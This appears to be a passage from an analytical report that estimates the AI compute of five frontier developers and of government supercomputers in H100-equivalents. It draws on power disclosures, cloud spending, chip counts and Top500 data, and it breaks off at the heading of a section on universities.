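Of the five, only OpenAI has published its total capacity over time. It gave 0.2 gigawatts (GW) for the end of 2023, 0.6 GW for 2024 and an estimated 1.9 GW for 2025. To convert these figures into H100e, an estimator has to decide what the gigawatts measure and which chips they power.

OpenAI's power figures could measure IT power or gross power, which also includes cooling and other building loads and is typically 1.1 to 1.7 times as large. Epoch AI puts the chance that OpenAI meant IT power at 90%, because technology companies usually quote IT power and because a gross power figure would imply that OpenAI has surprisingly little compute, just over 1 million H100e.

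For the chips, Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI's new capacity each year had the same mix as Nvidia's sales about one quarter earlier. OpenAI rents mostly Nvidia chips on contracts that last several years, so older chips stay in the fleet. With its share of the server and network, a Hopper chip needs about 1,453 watts and a GB200 about 2,090. One megawatt therefore runs 688 H100e of Hoppers or 1,211 H100e of GB200s. A simplified version of the calculation looks like this:

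| Capacity added | Megawatts | H100e per megawatt | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2023, A100s and early H100s | 200 | 515 | 103,000 |
| 2024, Hoppers | 400 | 688 | 275,000 |
| 2025, Hoppers | 430 | 688 | 296,000 |
| 2025, Blackwells | 870 | 1,211 | 1,054,000 |
| **Total** | **1,900** | **909** | **1.73 million** |

The first row is Epoch AI's published estimate. The 2025 split follows from its assumption that OpenAI ended the year with about 1.5 Hoppers for every Blackwell. The full model also allows for rounding, errors in OpenAI's figure and different deployment lags. Its median is 1.74 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million.

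The estimate depends heavily on the mix of chips. If all 1.9 GW powered Hoppers, OpenAI would have 1.3 million H100e, and if it all powered GB200s, it would have 2.3 million. Applying the same ratio of H100e to power to every data centre can easily give a figure outside the published interval.

OpenAI's spending provides a separate check. Its cloud bill reportedly rose from $6.8 billion in 2024 to $16.3 billion in 2025. Because the bill was growing, the rate of spending in December was well above the total for the year. With steady exponential growth, it would have been about $24.4 billion a year. The conversion is:

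**H100e rented = yearly rate of spending ÷ (price per H100e-hour × 8,760 hours)**

Epoch AI's median from this method is 1.64 million H100e, with an interval of 1.14 to 2.41 million. Assuming steady growth, that implies a price of about $1.70 per H100e-hour, which is plausible because long-term contracts cost roughly $1.30 to $1.60 in August 2025 and earlier ones cost more. Dividing the year's total of $16.3 billion by the same price would give 1.09 million, which is a third too low.

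The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, when the spending method gives 506,000 H100e and the power method gives 384,000. The close match for 2025 may be partly luck, although the intervals overlap in both years. Epoch AI prefers the power method because OpenAI disclosed its year-end capacity directly, while the spending method requires inferring a year-end rate.

### Anthropic, from a rival's memo

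The main source for Anthropic's capacity at the end of 2025 is a memo from OpenAI to its investors, which put it at 1.4 GW. OpenAI had a reason to understate the figure because it was promoting its lead in compute, as taekim reported in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*. Epoch AI uses the figure but gives a range of about 1.0 to 1.9 GW.

Anthropic rents Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and Nvidia GPUs, so Nvidia's sales mix doesn't describe its fleet. Epoch AI assumes that Trainium2 chips took 52% of the power, at 754 H100e per megawatt, and that the rest of the fleet averaged 977:

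**1,377 MW × (0.52 × 754 + 0.48 × 977) ≈ 1.19 million H100e**

The 90% interval runs from 842,000 to 1.72 million. The estimate depends less on the guess about Trainium than on the memo. Raising Trainium2's share from 20% to 80% lowers it by only 15%, from 1.3 to 1.11 million.

Two checks on Anthropic's total give conflicting results. One makes a total above 1 million H100e believable. Anthropic used about 470,000 H100e at Amazon's campus in Indiana and probably another 200,000 or so at a site in Mississippi, and it rented Nvidia chips and TPUs elsewhere.

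Anthropic's spending suggests that it had less compute than the memo implies. It reportedly paid $6.8 billion for cloud compute in 2025, or 42% of OpenAI's bill, while the memo gave it about three-quarters of OpenAI's power. Anthropic's bill was $2.5 billion in 2024, so if its spending grew steadily, it had reached a rate of about $10.8 billion a year by the end of 2025. At OpenAI's implied price of $1.70 per H100e-hour, that would rent only 720,000 H100e, which is below the bottom of the interval. For the memo to be right, Anthropic must have paid nearer $1 per H100e-hour or increased its spending sharply late in the year. Both are possible, and Trainium chips and TPUs tend to be cheaper than Nvidia's. But the two Amazon sites alone would account for nearly all of the 720,000, so the spending figure is probably more misleading than the memo.

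### DeepMind, Meta's laboratory and SpaceXAI

For Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs, the estimate starts with the parent company's chips and excludes those not yet running. The hard part is working out what share of the rest goes to the laboratory.

| Step (medians) | Google DeepMind | Meta Superintelligence Labs |
|---|---|---|
| H100e the parent owned | 4.98 million | 2.31 million |
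| Share running | 69% | 74% |
| H100e running | 3.42 million | 1.72 million |
| Laboratory's share | 46% | 52% |
| H100e from the parent | 1.58 million | 0.89 million |
| H100e rented elsewhere | not modelled | 0.09 million |
| **Laboratory's total** | **1.58 million** | **1.00 million** |

Meta's total is slightly more than the sum of its parts because medians from a simulation don't add up exactly. The 2.31 million for Meta's whole fleet is a better figure than the 2 million worked out earlier from purchase shares.

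Google's finance chief said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute went to Google Cloud in 2025. Some of that half supports DeepMind, because Google Cloud sells access to the Gemini models. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind accounted for 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the internal half, or 46% of the total. The range for the total is 32% to 67%, which corresponds to between 1.0 and 2.5 million H100e.

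The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that DeepMind's training alone took about 40% of Google's compute. This is hard to reconcile with Google's own split, in which half the compute goes to internal use. Training and serving Gemini to consumers could together use all of that half, leaving nothing for advertising or search ranking. Google's accounts are weaker evidence. "Alphabet-level activities", which are mostly shared AI research, cost $16.8 billion in 2025, compared with OpenAI's R&D spending of $19 billion. Google makes its own chips and pays no cloud company's profit margin, so each dollar buys it more compute. An unknown part of the money goes to staff and other costs, but Epoch AI concludes that DeepMind may have had around 1 million H100e for R&D.

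The evidence on Meta is thinner. Analysts said on a podcast in mid-2025 that 50–60% of the company's GPUs ran recommendation systems, while SemiAnalysis assigned about half of the chips Meta added that year to the laboratory. Meta said early in 2025 that most of its capital spending would go to its "core business", but this sets no useful limit on the laboratory's share. If 70% of capital spending went on AI and 51% on the core business, the core business could include all of the 30% not spent on AI. Recommendation systems would then account for only 21% of capital spending, which is 30% of the AI part. Epoch AI's interval for the laboratory's share is 33% to 80%, which it says is rough.

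Meta also signed several large cloud contracts in 2025, but little of that capacity seems to have been running by December. CoreWeave's accounts for early 2026 show only two customers above 10% of revenue, almost certainly Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta was therefore paying CoreWeave at most $800 million a year, about a third of the full rate of their contract.

SpaceXAI is the easiest of the five to estimate, because SpaceX has published chip counts for its Colossus data centres in Tennessee. At the end of 2025, Colossus 1 had about 276,000 H100e and Colossus 2 had about 278,000. Rented capacity probably added 30,000 to 120,000. The main uncertainty is whether part of Colossus 2's next phase was already running.

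### The five developers' share

Epoch AI published these estimates in September 2026:

| Developer | H100e, December 2025 | 90% interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | its own power figures |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | guess at its share of Google's fleet |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | OpenAI's memo |
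| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | guess at its share of Meta's fleet |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | chip counts at Colossus |
| **Sum of medians** | **6.13 million** | | |

A later run of the model puts SpaceXAI at 635,000, which barely changes the total. The order of OpenAI and DeepMind is uncertain, but Anthropic was almost certainly behind OpenAI.

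Adding the low ends of the five intervals gives 4.3 million, and adding the high ends gives 8.8 million. That range is too wide, because the total would reach either end only if all five estimates were wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, a better approximation is to square each distance from the median to the end of the interval, add the squares and take the square root. This gives about 5.2 to 7.5 million. The true range is probably a little wider, since the DeepMind and Meta estimates both depend on Nvidia's total sales.

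The developers' share of world compute also depends on how many chips were running. Dividing 6.13 million by the three world totals gives anything from about half to under a third:

| Deployment lag | World compute running | Share, using the published medians | Share, with the same lag for Google and Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two quarters | 12 million | 51% | about 47% |
| One quarter | 16 million | 38% | 38% |
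| None | 20 million | 31% | about 36% |

Much of that spread comes from comparing running chips with sold chips, because the DeepMind and Meta figures already assume a lag of about one quarter and the 20 million they are divided by does not. The last column applies the same lag to Google's and Meta's fleets as to the world total, which narrows the range to 36–47%. The share is between about a third and just under half with the one-quarter lag that the evidence favours and the interval of 5.2 to 7.5 million. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* also concludes that the five probably had less than half. It suggests that much of the rest went to smaller language-model companies, open models, image and video generation, biology, robotics and recommendation systems.

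### Rented chips and partners' clouds

Google rents TPUs to Anthropic, so Epoch AI leaves those chips out of DeepMind's total to avoid counting them twice. The safest way to calculate any such total is to assign each chip to one user before adding, then check that the chips assigned to an owner's users don't exceed the number the owner has.

Models sold through a partner's cloud raise a similar problem. Anthropic's total already includes these chips, and Epoch AI estimates how many there are from the money that Anthropic shares with its partners:

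1. Anthropic reportedly passed $360 million of 2025 revenue to cloud companies.
2. That was probably 20–40% of what customers paid for Claude on those clouds, so total sales there were roughly $1 billion, or 20–25% of Anthropic's inference revenue.
3. Inference made up less than half of Anthropic's compute, so these sales used about 10% of the total.

The earlier *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* added roughly 25% to Anthropic's compute to account for such chips. The later figure of 1.19 million already includes them, so adding the 25% to it would count them twice.

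The Microsoft chips that OpenAI's figure probably leaves out could equal up to 25% of OpenAI's own fleet, or about 435,000 H100e. Including them would make the comparison with Anthropic more consistent and raise OpenAI's total to nearly 2.2 million. The lower figure is a better measure of research capacity, because OpenAI doesn't control those chips. It has also received no share of the revenue from them since April 2026.

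### Experiments, training runs and inference

The R&D half of OpenAI's compute cost about $8 billion in 2025 and corresponds to around 900,000 H100e at year-end. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for training and other R&D in 2025, and $2.7 billion on compute for inference. If chips followed the same 60:40 split, Anthropic had about 720,000 H100e for R&D, and its gap with OpenAI was much smaller in R&D than in total compute. The estimate of 1 million for DeepMind is much rougher, and there is no comparable figure for Meta's laboratory or SpaceXAI.

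OpenAI is not the only developer that spends most of its R&D compute on something other than the training runs behind released models. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* compares OpenAI with two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed their shares in Hong Kong. The cost of a final run comes from this formula:

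**cost = training operations ÷ (peak speed per chip × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour**

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a program achieves. Epoch AI mostly assumes 15–35%, and lower values for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.

| Developer | Period of R&D spending | R&D compute spending | Share for final training runs |
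|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

The rest went to experiments, synthetic training data, unreleased models and other research. MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on one family of video models whose training compute is uncertain. Without that family, the share is 12.2%. Three companies are too few to test whether companies behind the frontier need fewer experiments because they can copy what works. The shares also measure spending. Experiments probably account for a smaller share of the operations performed than of the cost, because they lose more chip time to failed jobs and waiting than final runs do.

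R&D and inference are becoming harder to separate as developers use AI agents for research. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, was recently doubling about every month. A 2025 estimate of the split between R&D and inference may therefore understate how much inference is now used for research, and company accounts don't show whether that inference is counted as R&D.

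### Anthropic's disclosure about training compute

On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released that year were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and that public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Kaplan credits rapid algorithmic progress. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish also said that outsiders generally overestimate Claude's training compute, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

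The disclosure led Vladimir Nesov to lower a guess for the Claude Opus 4 series from about 50,000 H100s' worth of compute to about 25,000, in a reply on the forum LessWrong to backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*. Nesov also pointed out that "most" leaves room for the largest models, such as Claude Fable, to have used more than 10²⁶. The figure includes reinforcement learning as well as the first stage of training.

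It has almost no bearing on the estimate of Anthropic's fleet, which is based on electricity, spending and data centres. A run of 10²⁶ operations is small relative to the fleet's capacity. An H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second at peak. At 25% utilisation, the run would take 112 million chip-hours, or about four days on all 1.19 million H100e that Anthropic had at the end of 2025. At $2 per chip-hour, it would cost $225 million, about 5% of the company's R&D compute spending that year.

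A corrected estimate of training compute does change the estimated split of spending within R&D. If an outsider had estimated a model's training compute at 3 × 10²⁶ operations, the estimated cost of its final run would be about $670 million on the same assumptions. Correcting the estimate to 10²⁶ moves $450 million to experiments and other research, while the R&D total stays the same. Kaplan's statement is about Claude, so it doesn't affect Epoch AI's 9.6% figure for OpenAI either.

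### The picture in late 2026

New rental contracts have changed who uses the chips since December 2025, the date of these estimates. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 (about 280,000 H100e) and part of Colossus 2 for $1.25 billion a month. Google agreed to rent 110,000 GPUs for $920 million a month starting in October, and the start-up Reflection AI rented a smaller amount.

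State of AI Report's *Compute Index* (2026) lists 550,000 Blackwell GPUs at Colossus 2 in late September, a number from a post by SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk. At 2.53 H100e each, they equal 1.39 million H100e, and adding Colossus 1 brings SpaceX's total to about 1.67 million. Subtracting Colossus 1 and Google's 280,000 H100e leaves at most 1.1 million for SpaceXAI, and subtracting Reflection's share and Anthropic's part of Colossus 2 would lower that further. Crediting SpaceXAI with everything SpaceX owns would overstate its compute by at least half.

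The rents also show that an estimate based on 2026 spending can be badly wrong if it uses 2025 prices. If Google's GPUs are Blackwells, Google is paying about $4.50 per H100e-hour, roughly three times the price of long contracts in 2025. At the 2025 price of about $1.34, Anthropic's $15 billion a year would imply nearly 1.3 million H100e, more than three-quarters of the compute at the two sites. Estimates based on 2026 spending need current prices, and preferably a count of the chips.

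Contracts for later years are much larger. State of AI Report's register includes these:

| Developer | Supplier | Size |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Nvidia | 10 GW |
| OpenAI | Broadcom | 10 GW of chips designed by OpenAI, by 2029 |
| OpenAI | AMD | 6 GW |
| OpenAI | Oracle | about 4.5 GW, $300 billion |
| OpenAI | Amazon | about 2 GW of Trainium chips |
| Anthropic | Google and Broadcom | 5 GW of TPUs |
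| Anthropic | AMD | up to 2 GW, starting in 2027 |
| Anthropic | Microsoft and Nvidia | $30 billion of cloud compute, plus up to 1 GW |
| Meta | CoreWeave | $35.2 billion |
| Meta | Nebius | up to $27 billion |

OpenAI's rows add up to 32.5 GW, 17 times what it had at the end of 2025, but the sum means little. Some contracts are for chips and others are for data centres to put them in, so Nvidia's 10 GW and Oracle's 4.5 GW may include some of the same machines. Most of the capacity also hasn't been built yet. OpenAI's own forecast for 2027 was "low double-digit" gigawatts.

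OpenAI and Anthropic are growing faster than the industry. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, more than in all of 2025. Anthropic's spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines Anthropic's building plans and concludes that financing doesn't appear to be the immediate limit.

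Some outside forecasts give each company 5–6 GW by the end of 2026, which suggests that their compute will have grown about fourfold in a year:

| | End of 2025 | End of 2026 (projection) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic | 2.9 million H100e | 11.7 million H100e |
| World compute running, with a one-quarter lag | 16 million H100e | 42 million H100e |
| Their share | 18% | 28% |

Both numbers for 2026 are projections. If the two companies' compute only tripled, their share would reach 21%. The combined share of all five developers is harder to project, because nobody outside Google and Meta knows how those two have divided their new chips. SpaceXAI's share of its parent's fleet has certainly fallen, but some of the chips it gave up went to Anthropic, so those chips still count towards the five developers' share.

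The two leaders can't grow faster than the industry for long. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* considers a case where they start with 20% of world compute and quadruple their own compute every year while the world total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, they could grow only about as fast as the supply of chips.

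## Adding up government machines

Nvidia and AMD don't report how many chips they sell to governments, so state-owned machines are included in the 3.2 million H100e that the ownership data leave unassigned. Estimating the government total therefore requires adding up individual machines. Governments often announce exactly how many chips they bought, so counting the chips is easier than deciding which machines belong to a government and which already exist.

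### Where to find the machines

The State of AI Compute Index counts GPUs by owner. Its GPU counts cover only Nvidia chips, so they miss the three largest US government machines, which use AMD and Intel chips. State of AI Report's *Compute Index Sources* gives the evidence for each entry as of 1 October 2026 and labels machines as deployed, installing or announced. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) describes the counts for national machines as exact where operators publish them, and the counts for large private fleets as estimates.

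The Top500 list covers every chipmaker, but its scores are a poor measure of AI compute. Twice a year it ranks supercomputers by how fast they solve a large system of equations with 64-bit numbers, while AI mostly uses 16 bits or fewer. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* compares Microsoft's Eagle with Japan's Fugaku, which has a similar Top500 score. Eagle is about seven times as fast at 8 bits because it has GPUs and Fugaku doesn't.

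China's LineShine has topped the TOP500 list since June 2026. Associated Press' *Chinese supercomputer displaces US machines as world's fastest for first time* (2026) reports that it runs entirely on ordinary processors, so it adds nothing to a count of AI chips. A more generous estimate starts from its 64-bit peak of 2.736 quintillion operations per second, given in TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). If speed doubled with each halving of precision, LineShine would equal about 11,000 H100e, a quarter of the figure for El Capitan, the American machine it displaced.

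Owners also choose whether to submit results. The Next Platform (2025) names China's national laboratories and the University of Illinois's supercomputing centre among those that don't. An entry may cover only part of a machine. According to Intel's *Aurora Supercomputer Ranks Fastest for AI* (2024), Aurora's 2024 benchmark run used 9,234 of its 10,624 nodes. Each node has six GPUs, so an estimate based on that run would be 55,404 GPUs instead of 63,744.

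### What the 80% figure measures

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Konstantin Pilz and colleagues) found that companies held about 80% of AI supercomputer performance in March 2025, up from less than 40% in 2019. The public share fell from about 60% to about 15%. These figures come from a sample that covers only 10–20% of global AI computing capacity, though Epoch AI summarises the result as the private share of "global AI computing capacity".

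The team searched Google for announcements one 12-day window at a time, used a language model to pull out the names of machines, added entries from the Top500 and other lists, and checked the results by hand. They classed a machine as private if a company owned it and as public if a government or university did. They used a third category for machines that had owners from both sectors, and for private projects that got more than 25% of their money from a government.

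The sample's coverage is very uneven. It includes 20–37% of the H100s made by the end of 2024 but less than 4% of Google's TPUs, and 43% of Meta's H100s but none of Apple's. Pilz and colleagues think they cover government machines much better than company ones, because governments are more open about their projects. The sample therefore makes the public share look too large. A simple correction is:

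**public share of the world = public share of the sample × the sample's coverage of the world ÷ its coverage of public machines**

If the sample includes every public machine, the public share of the world's compute is 15% × 10–20%, or 1.5–3%. If it includes half of them, the share is 3–6%. The uncorrected 15% would be right only if the sample covered public and private machines equally well. That is very unlikely, because the hyperscalers, Chinese companies, CoreWeave and xAI together held about 84% of the world's compute at the end of 2025. A public share of 15% would leave about 1% for Tesla, every other neocloud and all other businesses that buy chips.

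The fall in the public share is more reliable than the estimate for any single year. Uneven coverage inflates the public share every year, but coverage would have had to change drastically to produce a fall from 60% to 15%. Epoch AI also finds that the total power of public clusters grew 1.8-fold a year, while that of private clusters grew 2.7-fold.

The sample can't be used to extend the trend to late 2026, because Epoch AI has retired the dataset. The dataset also included a machine only if, when it opened, it had at least 1% of the leading machine's performance. The leading machine is now SpaceX's Colossus 2, at about 1.39 million H100e, so a new machine would need about 13,900 H100e to qualify. Only three of the government machines below are that large.

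### A total from named machines

The sum below covers machines that serve as national facilities, whoever runs them. Universities run two of these, Isambard-AI in Bristol and Alps in Switzerland, so a university total must exclude them. The sum excludes machines that universities own for their own use, such as Shaheen III at KAUST in Saudi Arabia. It also excludes Denmark's Gefion, because a private foundation owns 85% of the company behind it.

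State of AI Report supplies the Nvidia counts. The three big US Energy Department machines need other sources:

- **El Capitan**, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, has 44,544 AMD MI300A chips, according to LLNL's *Reference Systems*. AMD rates the chip at 1.96 quadrillion dense 8-bit operations per second, or 0.99 H100e.
- **Frontier**, at Oak Ridge, has 9,408 nodes with four AMD MI250X chips each, as Shu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Survey of HPC in US Research Institutions*, describe. That makes 37,632 chips. AMD rates each at 383 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or 0.19 H100e.
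- **Aurora**, at Argonne, has 63,744 Intel GPUs, according to ALCF's *Aurora System Overview*. Intel's peak rating is about 1,680 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or 0.85 H100e.

| Machine | Country | AI chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | US | 63,744 Intel Max 1550 | 54,100 |
| El Capitan | US | 44,544 AMD MI300A | 44,100 |
| JUPITER | Germany | 23,536 GH200 | 23,500 |
| Alps | Switzerland | 10,752 GH200, 576 A100 | 10,900 |
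| Frontier | US | 37,632 AMD MI250X | 7,300 |
| ABCI 3.0 | Japan | 6,128 H200 | 6,100 |
| Venado, Perlmutter, Polaris | US | 2,560 GH200, 9,408 A100 | 5,500 |
| Isambard-AI | UK | 5,448 GH200 | 5,400 |
| MareNostrum 5 | Spain | 4,480 H100 | 4,500 |
| Leonardo | Italy | 13,824 A100 | 4,400 |
| Nano4 | Taiwan | 1,760 H200, 144 GB200 | 2,100 |
| ASPIRE 2A, 2A+ and 2B | Singapore | 1,856 H100 and H200, 352 A100 | 2,000 |
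| Jean Zay | France | 1,456 H100, 416 A100 | 1,600 |
| Arrhenius | Sweden | 1,528 GH200 | 1,500 |
| **Total** | | | **173,000** |

Aurora, El Capitan and Frontier provide 61% of the total, and none of them uses Nvidia chips. Counting only Nvidia machines would reduce the total to 67,500 and make the United States appear to have less public compute than Switzerland.

Frontier's 8-bit and 16-bit ratings differ, though the two usually agree for other machines. Its chips run no faster at 8 bits than at 16, while an H100 runs twice as fast at 8 bits. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* lists Frontier at 14,566 H100e in a table based on 16-bit speeds, which is twice the figure used here. Using the higher figure would raise the total by 4%.

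Aurora is the largest entry and the least certain. Pilz and colleagues call El Capitan the largest known public machine, with 22% of the performance of xAI's Colossus at the time. By Intel's rating, Aurora would have had 27% of Colossus's performance, so Pilz and colleagues must have rated it lower or left it out. If Aurora equalled El Capitan, the total would fall by 10,000 H100e, or 6%.

Livermore's page on El Capitan lists 44,544 chips, but it also lists 11,520 nodes, which at four chips each would make 46,080. The page's totals for processor cores and memory both match 44,544.

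The table also leaves out smaller machines with AMD chips, such as Adastra2 in France, which has 112 MI300As. It would take hundreds of machines that size to change the total much.

### The share of world compute

These government machines are all running, so their total should be compared with the chips running worldwide on the same date. At the end of 2025, the world had about 16 million H100e in operation. Government machines made up about 169,000 of these, or 1.1%, excluding Nano4 and Arrhenius, which opened later. For October 2026, projected chip sales with a one-quarter lag give 33 million H100e running, and the government share is 0.5%.

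The share halved in nine months because the world's stock roughly doubled while governments added almost nothing. Additions to the Top500 supercomputer list slowed too, with 27 new systems in November 2026, by far the fewest ever, and no change in the top ten since June (TOP500, 2026).

The 1.1% is a little below the 1.5–3% that the corrected sample gives for March 2025. Part of the gap is a real decline, and part arises because the sample includes Chinese state machines and university clusters, which the table omits. The sample can also be used to check the total of 173,000 H100e. Its US machines add up to 850,000 H100e, about 75% of its performance, so the whole sample is about 1.13 million. 15% of that is 170,000. The match is this close partly by luck, because JUPITER opened after the sample ended.

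### Deployed, installing and announced

An estimate that mixes running machines with planned ones can easily be more than twice too high. In October 2026 the public machines in the State of AI index, with the three Energy Department machines added, broke down like this:

| Status | Machines | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Deployed | those in the table above | 173,000 |
| Installing | an upgrade to Leonardo; Cech, a US test system | 1,700 |
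| Announced in Europe | IT4LIA, Blue Swan, HammerHAI, Mimer and an upgrade to MareNostrum 5 | 31,000 |
| Announced in the US | Solstice and Equinox, at Argonne | 253,000–278,000 |

Solstice alone could exceed all the government machines now running combined. It is planned to have 100,000 Blackwell GPUs, equivalent to 230,000 H100e if they are B200s and 253,000 if they are GB200s. But Argonne says that both its new systems are "in the planning stages". At October 2026 levels of world compute, Solstice would add 0.7–0.8 percentage points to the government share. If the world's stock keeps doubling every nine months, each nine-month delay would halve that addition.

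The labels can be wrong too. In July 2026 Air Street Press counted a 13,800-GPU cluster belonging to the French company Mistral as live, which made it 14% of the deployed GPUs of its type in the index. By October the index listed the cluster as "installing" again, because no one had confirmed that it was operating. The MareNostrum 5 upgrade missed its mid-2026 target, and no one has publicly confirmed its installation. A machine should count as deployed only when its operator reports users, a benchmark result or revenue from it.

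Whether to count the European Union's planned gigafactories as government compute depends on who will own them as well as when they will be built. The European think tank interface describes plans for five sites with at least 100,000 H100e each, with a public fund paying about a third of the capital cost. Crediting governments with all 500,000 H100e would nearly quadruple their current total, while crediting them with a third would roughly double it. If companies end up controlling the sites, this report's ownership rule would credit governments with none.

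### Sovereign AI

The total so far leaves out sovereign AI projects, which are government-backed but mostly company-owned. They accounted for about 15% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025. Epoch AI calls "sovereign AI" a marketing term without a clear definition.

Counting all of these projects as government compute would raise the government share of all chips sold by the end of 2025 from 0.8%, for state-owned machines alone, to about 7%. This assumes that sovereign projects got the same share of Nvidia's compute as of its revenue. Nvidia has sold about 13 million H100e since 2022. Epoch AI estimates that it shipped almost three times as many in 2025 as in 2024, so about two-thirds of the total, or 8.7 million, dates from 2025. Under the revenue assumption, sovereign projects bought 1.3 million H100e that year.

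The 1.3 million figure is at least plausible. It would be about 40% of the unassigned chips, and much of it would belong to neoclouds outside the United States. But a government that helps a company buy chips doesn't necessarily decide what runs on them. In estimating research capacity, the 0.8% is therefore closer to what governments control than the 7%, which is an upper limit on what they might influence.

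Spending figures can't replace chip counts. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), tracks 185 government-backed projects and finds that the United Arab Emirates and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of disclosed investment. But Nvidia says its sovereign sales come mainly from Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the UK. One likely reason for the difference is that the CNAS totals combine early plans with money already spent.

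Estimating a project's chips from its budget can give far too high a count. CNAS lists Abu Dhabi's sovereign cloud with a budget of $3.54 billion and more than 4,000 Blackwell GPUs. Dividing that budget by a price of $40,000 per GPU would give 88,500 GPUs. The listed figures work out to as much as $885,000 per GPU, over 20 times that price, so most of the money must go on other things or on later purchases. The CNAS list also includes JUPITER, so adding the list's projects to the table of national machines would count some of them twice.

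South Korea's chips are harder to classify because the government buys them and companies run them. NHN Cloud operates 6,120 B200s that the state bought, along with about 1,536 of its own, and Kakao operates another 2,040 for the state. At 2.3 H100e each, the 8,160 government-bought chips are worth 18,800 H100e. Counting them as government compute would place them between JUPITER and Alps and raise the government total by 11%.

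Much larger numbers circulate for the same country:

| Figure for South Korea | GPUs | H100e at 2.3 per GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Government-bought and running | 8,160 | 18,800 |
| Initial government deployment, as announced | 13,000 | 29,900 |
| Government plan | up to 50,000 | up to 115,000 |
| National announcement | 260,000 | 598,000 |

Most of the 260,000 GPUs in the announcement are for Samsung, SK Group, Hyundai and Naver. Some are slower workstation-class GPUs, so converting every chip at 2.3 overstates the compute. Counting all of them as government compute would more than quadruple the world total for government machines.

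The 8,160 chips should go on a separate line, because the ministry paid for them but the companies control them day to day. If the contracts showed who allocates the computing time, we could count the chips as either government or company compute. Public money can also fund a project without buying any chips. SK Telecom trained its A.X K1 model in a government-funded programme but bought the H200s itself, so they belong in the company column.

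### Secret machines and China

A government can keep a machine's work secret and still publish its size. El Capitan is in a secure facility, and its main task is simulating the ageing US nuclear stockpile, according to HotHardware's *AMD And HPE Unveil El Capitan, World's Most Powerful Supercomputer*, but Livermore publishes its chip count. Intelligence agencies rarely disclose this much about their machines.

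The sales data loosely limit what such agencies could own. Any chips they bought from Nvidia are probably among the unassigned ones. Secret machines would have to fit within the part of that group not yet accounted for, which is between 0.6 million and more than 2 million H100e. Even the low end is more than three times the total for the named machines.

Electricity use is another check. A site with GB200s totaling 100,000 H100e would need about 83 MW of IT power, twice what LineShine uses. Satellite images could reveal a building and cooling equipment on that scale, though they might not show who was using the site. If an agency rented its chips from Amazon or Microsoft instead, the ownership data would already include them under those companies.

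Chinese state holdings are also hard to estimate. Chinese owners stopped submitting machines to the Top500 in 2022, and although LineShine has since been submitted, TOP500 reports no other large new system from China. The sample behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* included 110,000 H100e in China in March 2025. To protect its sources, Epoch AI publishes the Chinese entries without names and rounds their specifications to one significant figure, so outsiders can't check which ones belong to the state.

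Still, any compute the Chinese state bought through official channels since 2022 should be part of the roughly 1.2 million H100e that all Chinese buyers held at the end of 2025. If the state owned a tenth of that, governments' share of the world's running compute at that date would rise from 1.1% to 1.8%, and if it owned half, to 4.8%. The state's portion depends heavily on whether state-owned firms such as China Telecom count as companies or as part of the state.

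### How much of the time goes to AI

Scientists use most of these machines for many kinds of work. Shu and colleagues list climate modelling, fusion, chemistry and AI among Frontier's main uses. Epoch AI notes that the US national laboratories run both traditional simulations and machine learning on their GPU clusters. Rated compute therefore overstates what governments have for AI, and operators seldom publish how much of it goes to each use.

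A rough calculation gives a sense of scale. Suppose El Capitan does no AI work, Isambard-AI and ABCI 3.0, which their operators built for AI, do nothing else, and the remaining machines spend a quarter of their time on it. The total is then:

**11,600 + 0.25 × 117,300 ≈ 41,000 H100e**

That is 0.12% of the compute running worldwide in October 2026. If the remaining machines spent half their time on AI, the figure would be about 70,000 H100e, or 0.2%. Both fractions are guesses. Logs of the chip-hours each project used on each machine would provide measurements instead. Some of those hours would belong to university teams that win time on national machines.

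The type of chip also matters, because most AI software is written first for Nvidia's chips. Excluding El Capitan, nearly half of the government total consists of Frontier's AMD chips and Aurora's Intel chips. The research firm SemiAnalysis judged AMD's MI300X less useful than Nvidia's H100 for large-scale training, even though the MI300X has a higher rated speed. A safety team with time on Aurora might have to adapt its software before it could run any agents there.

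## Measuring what universities have

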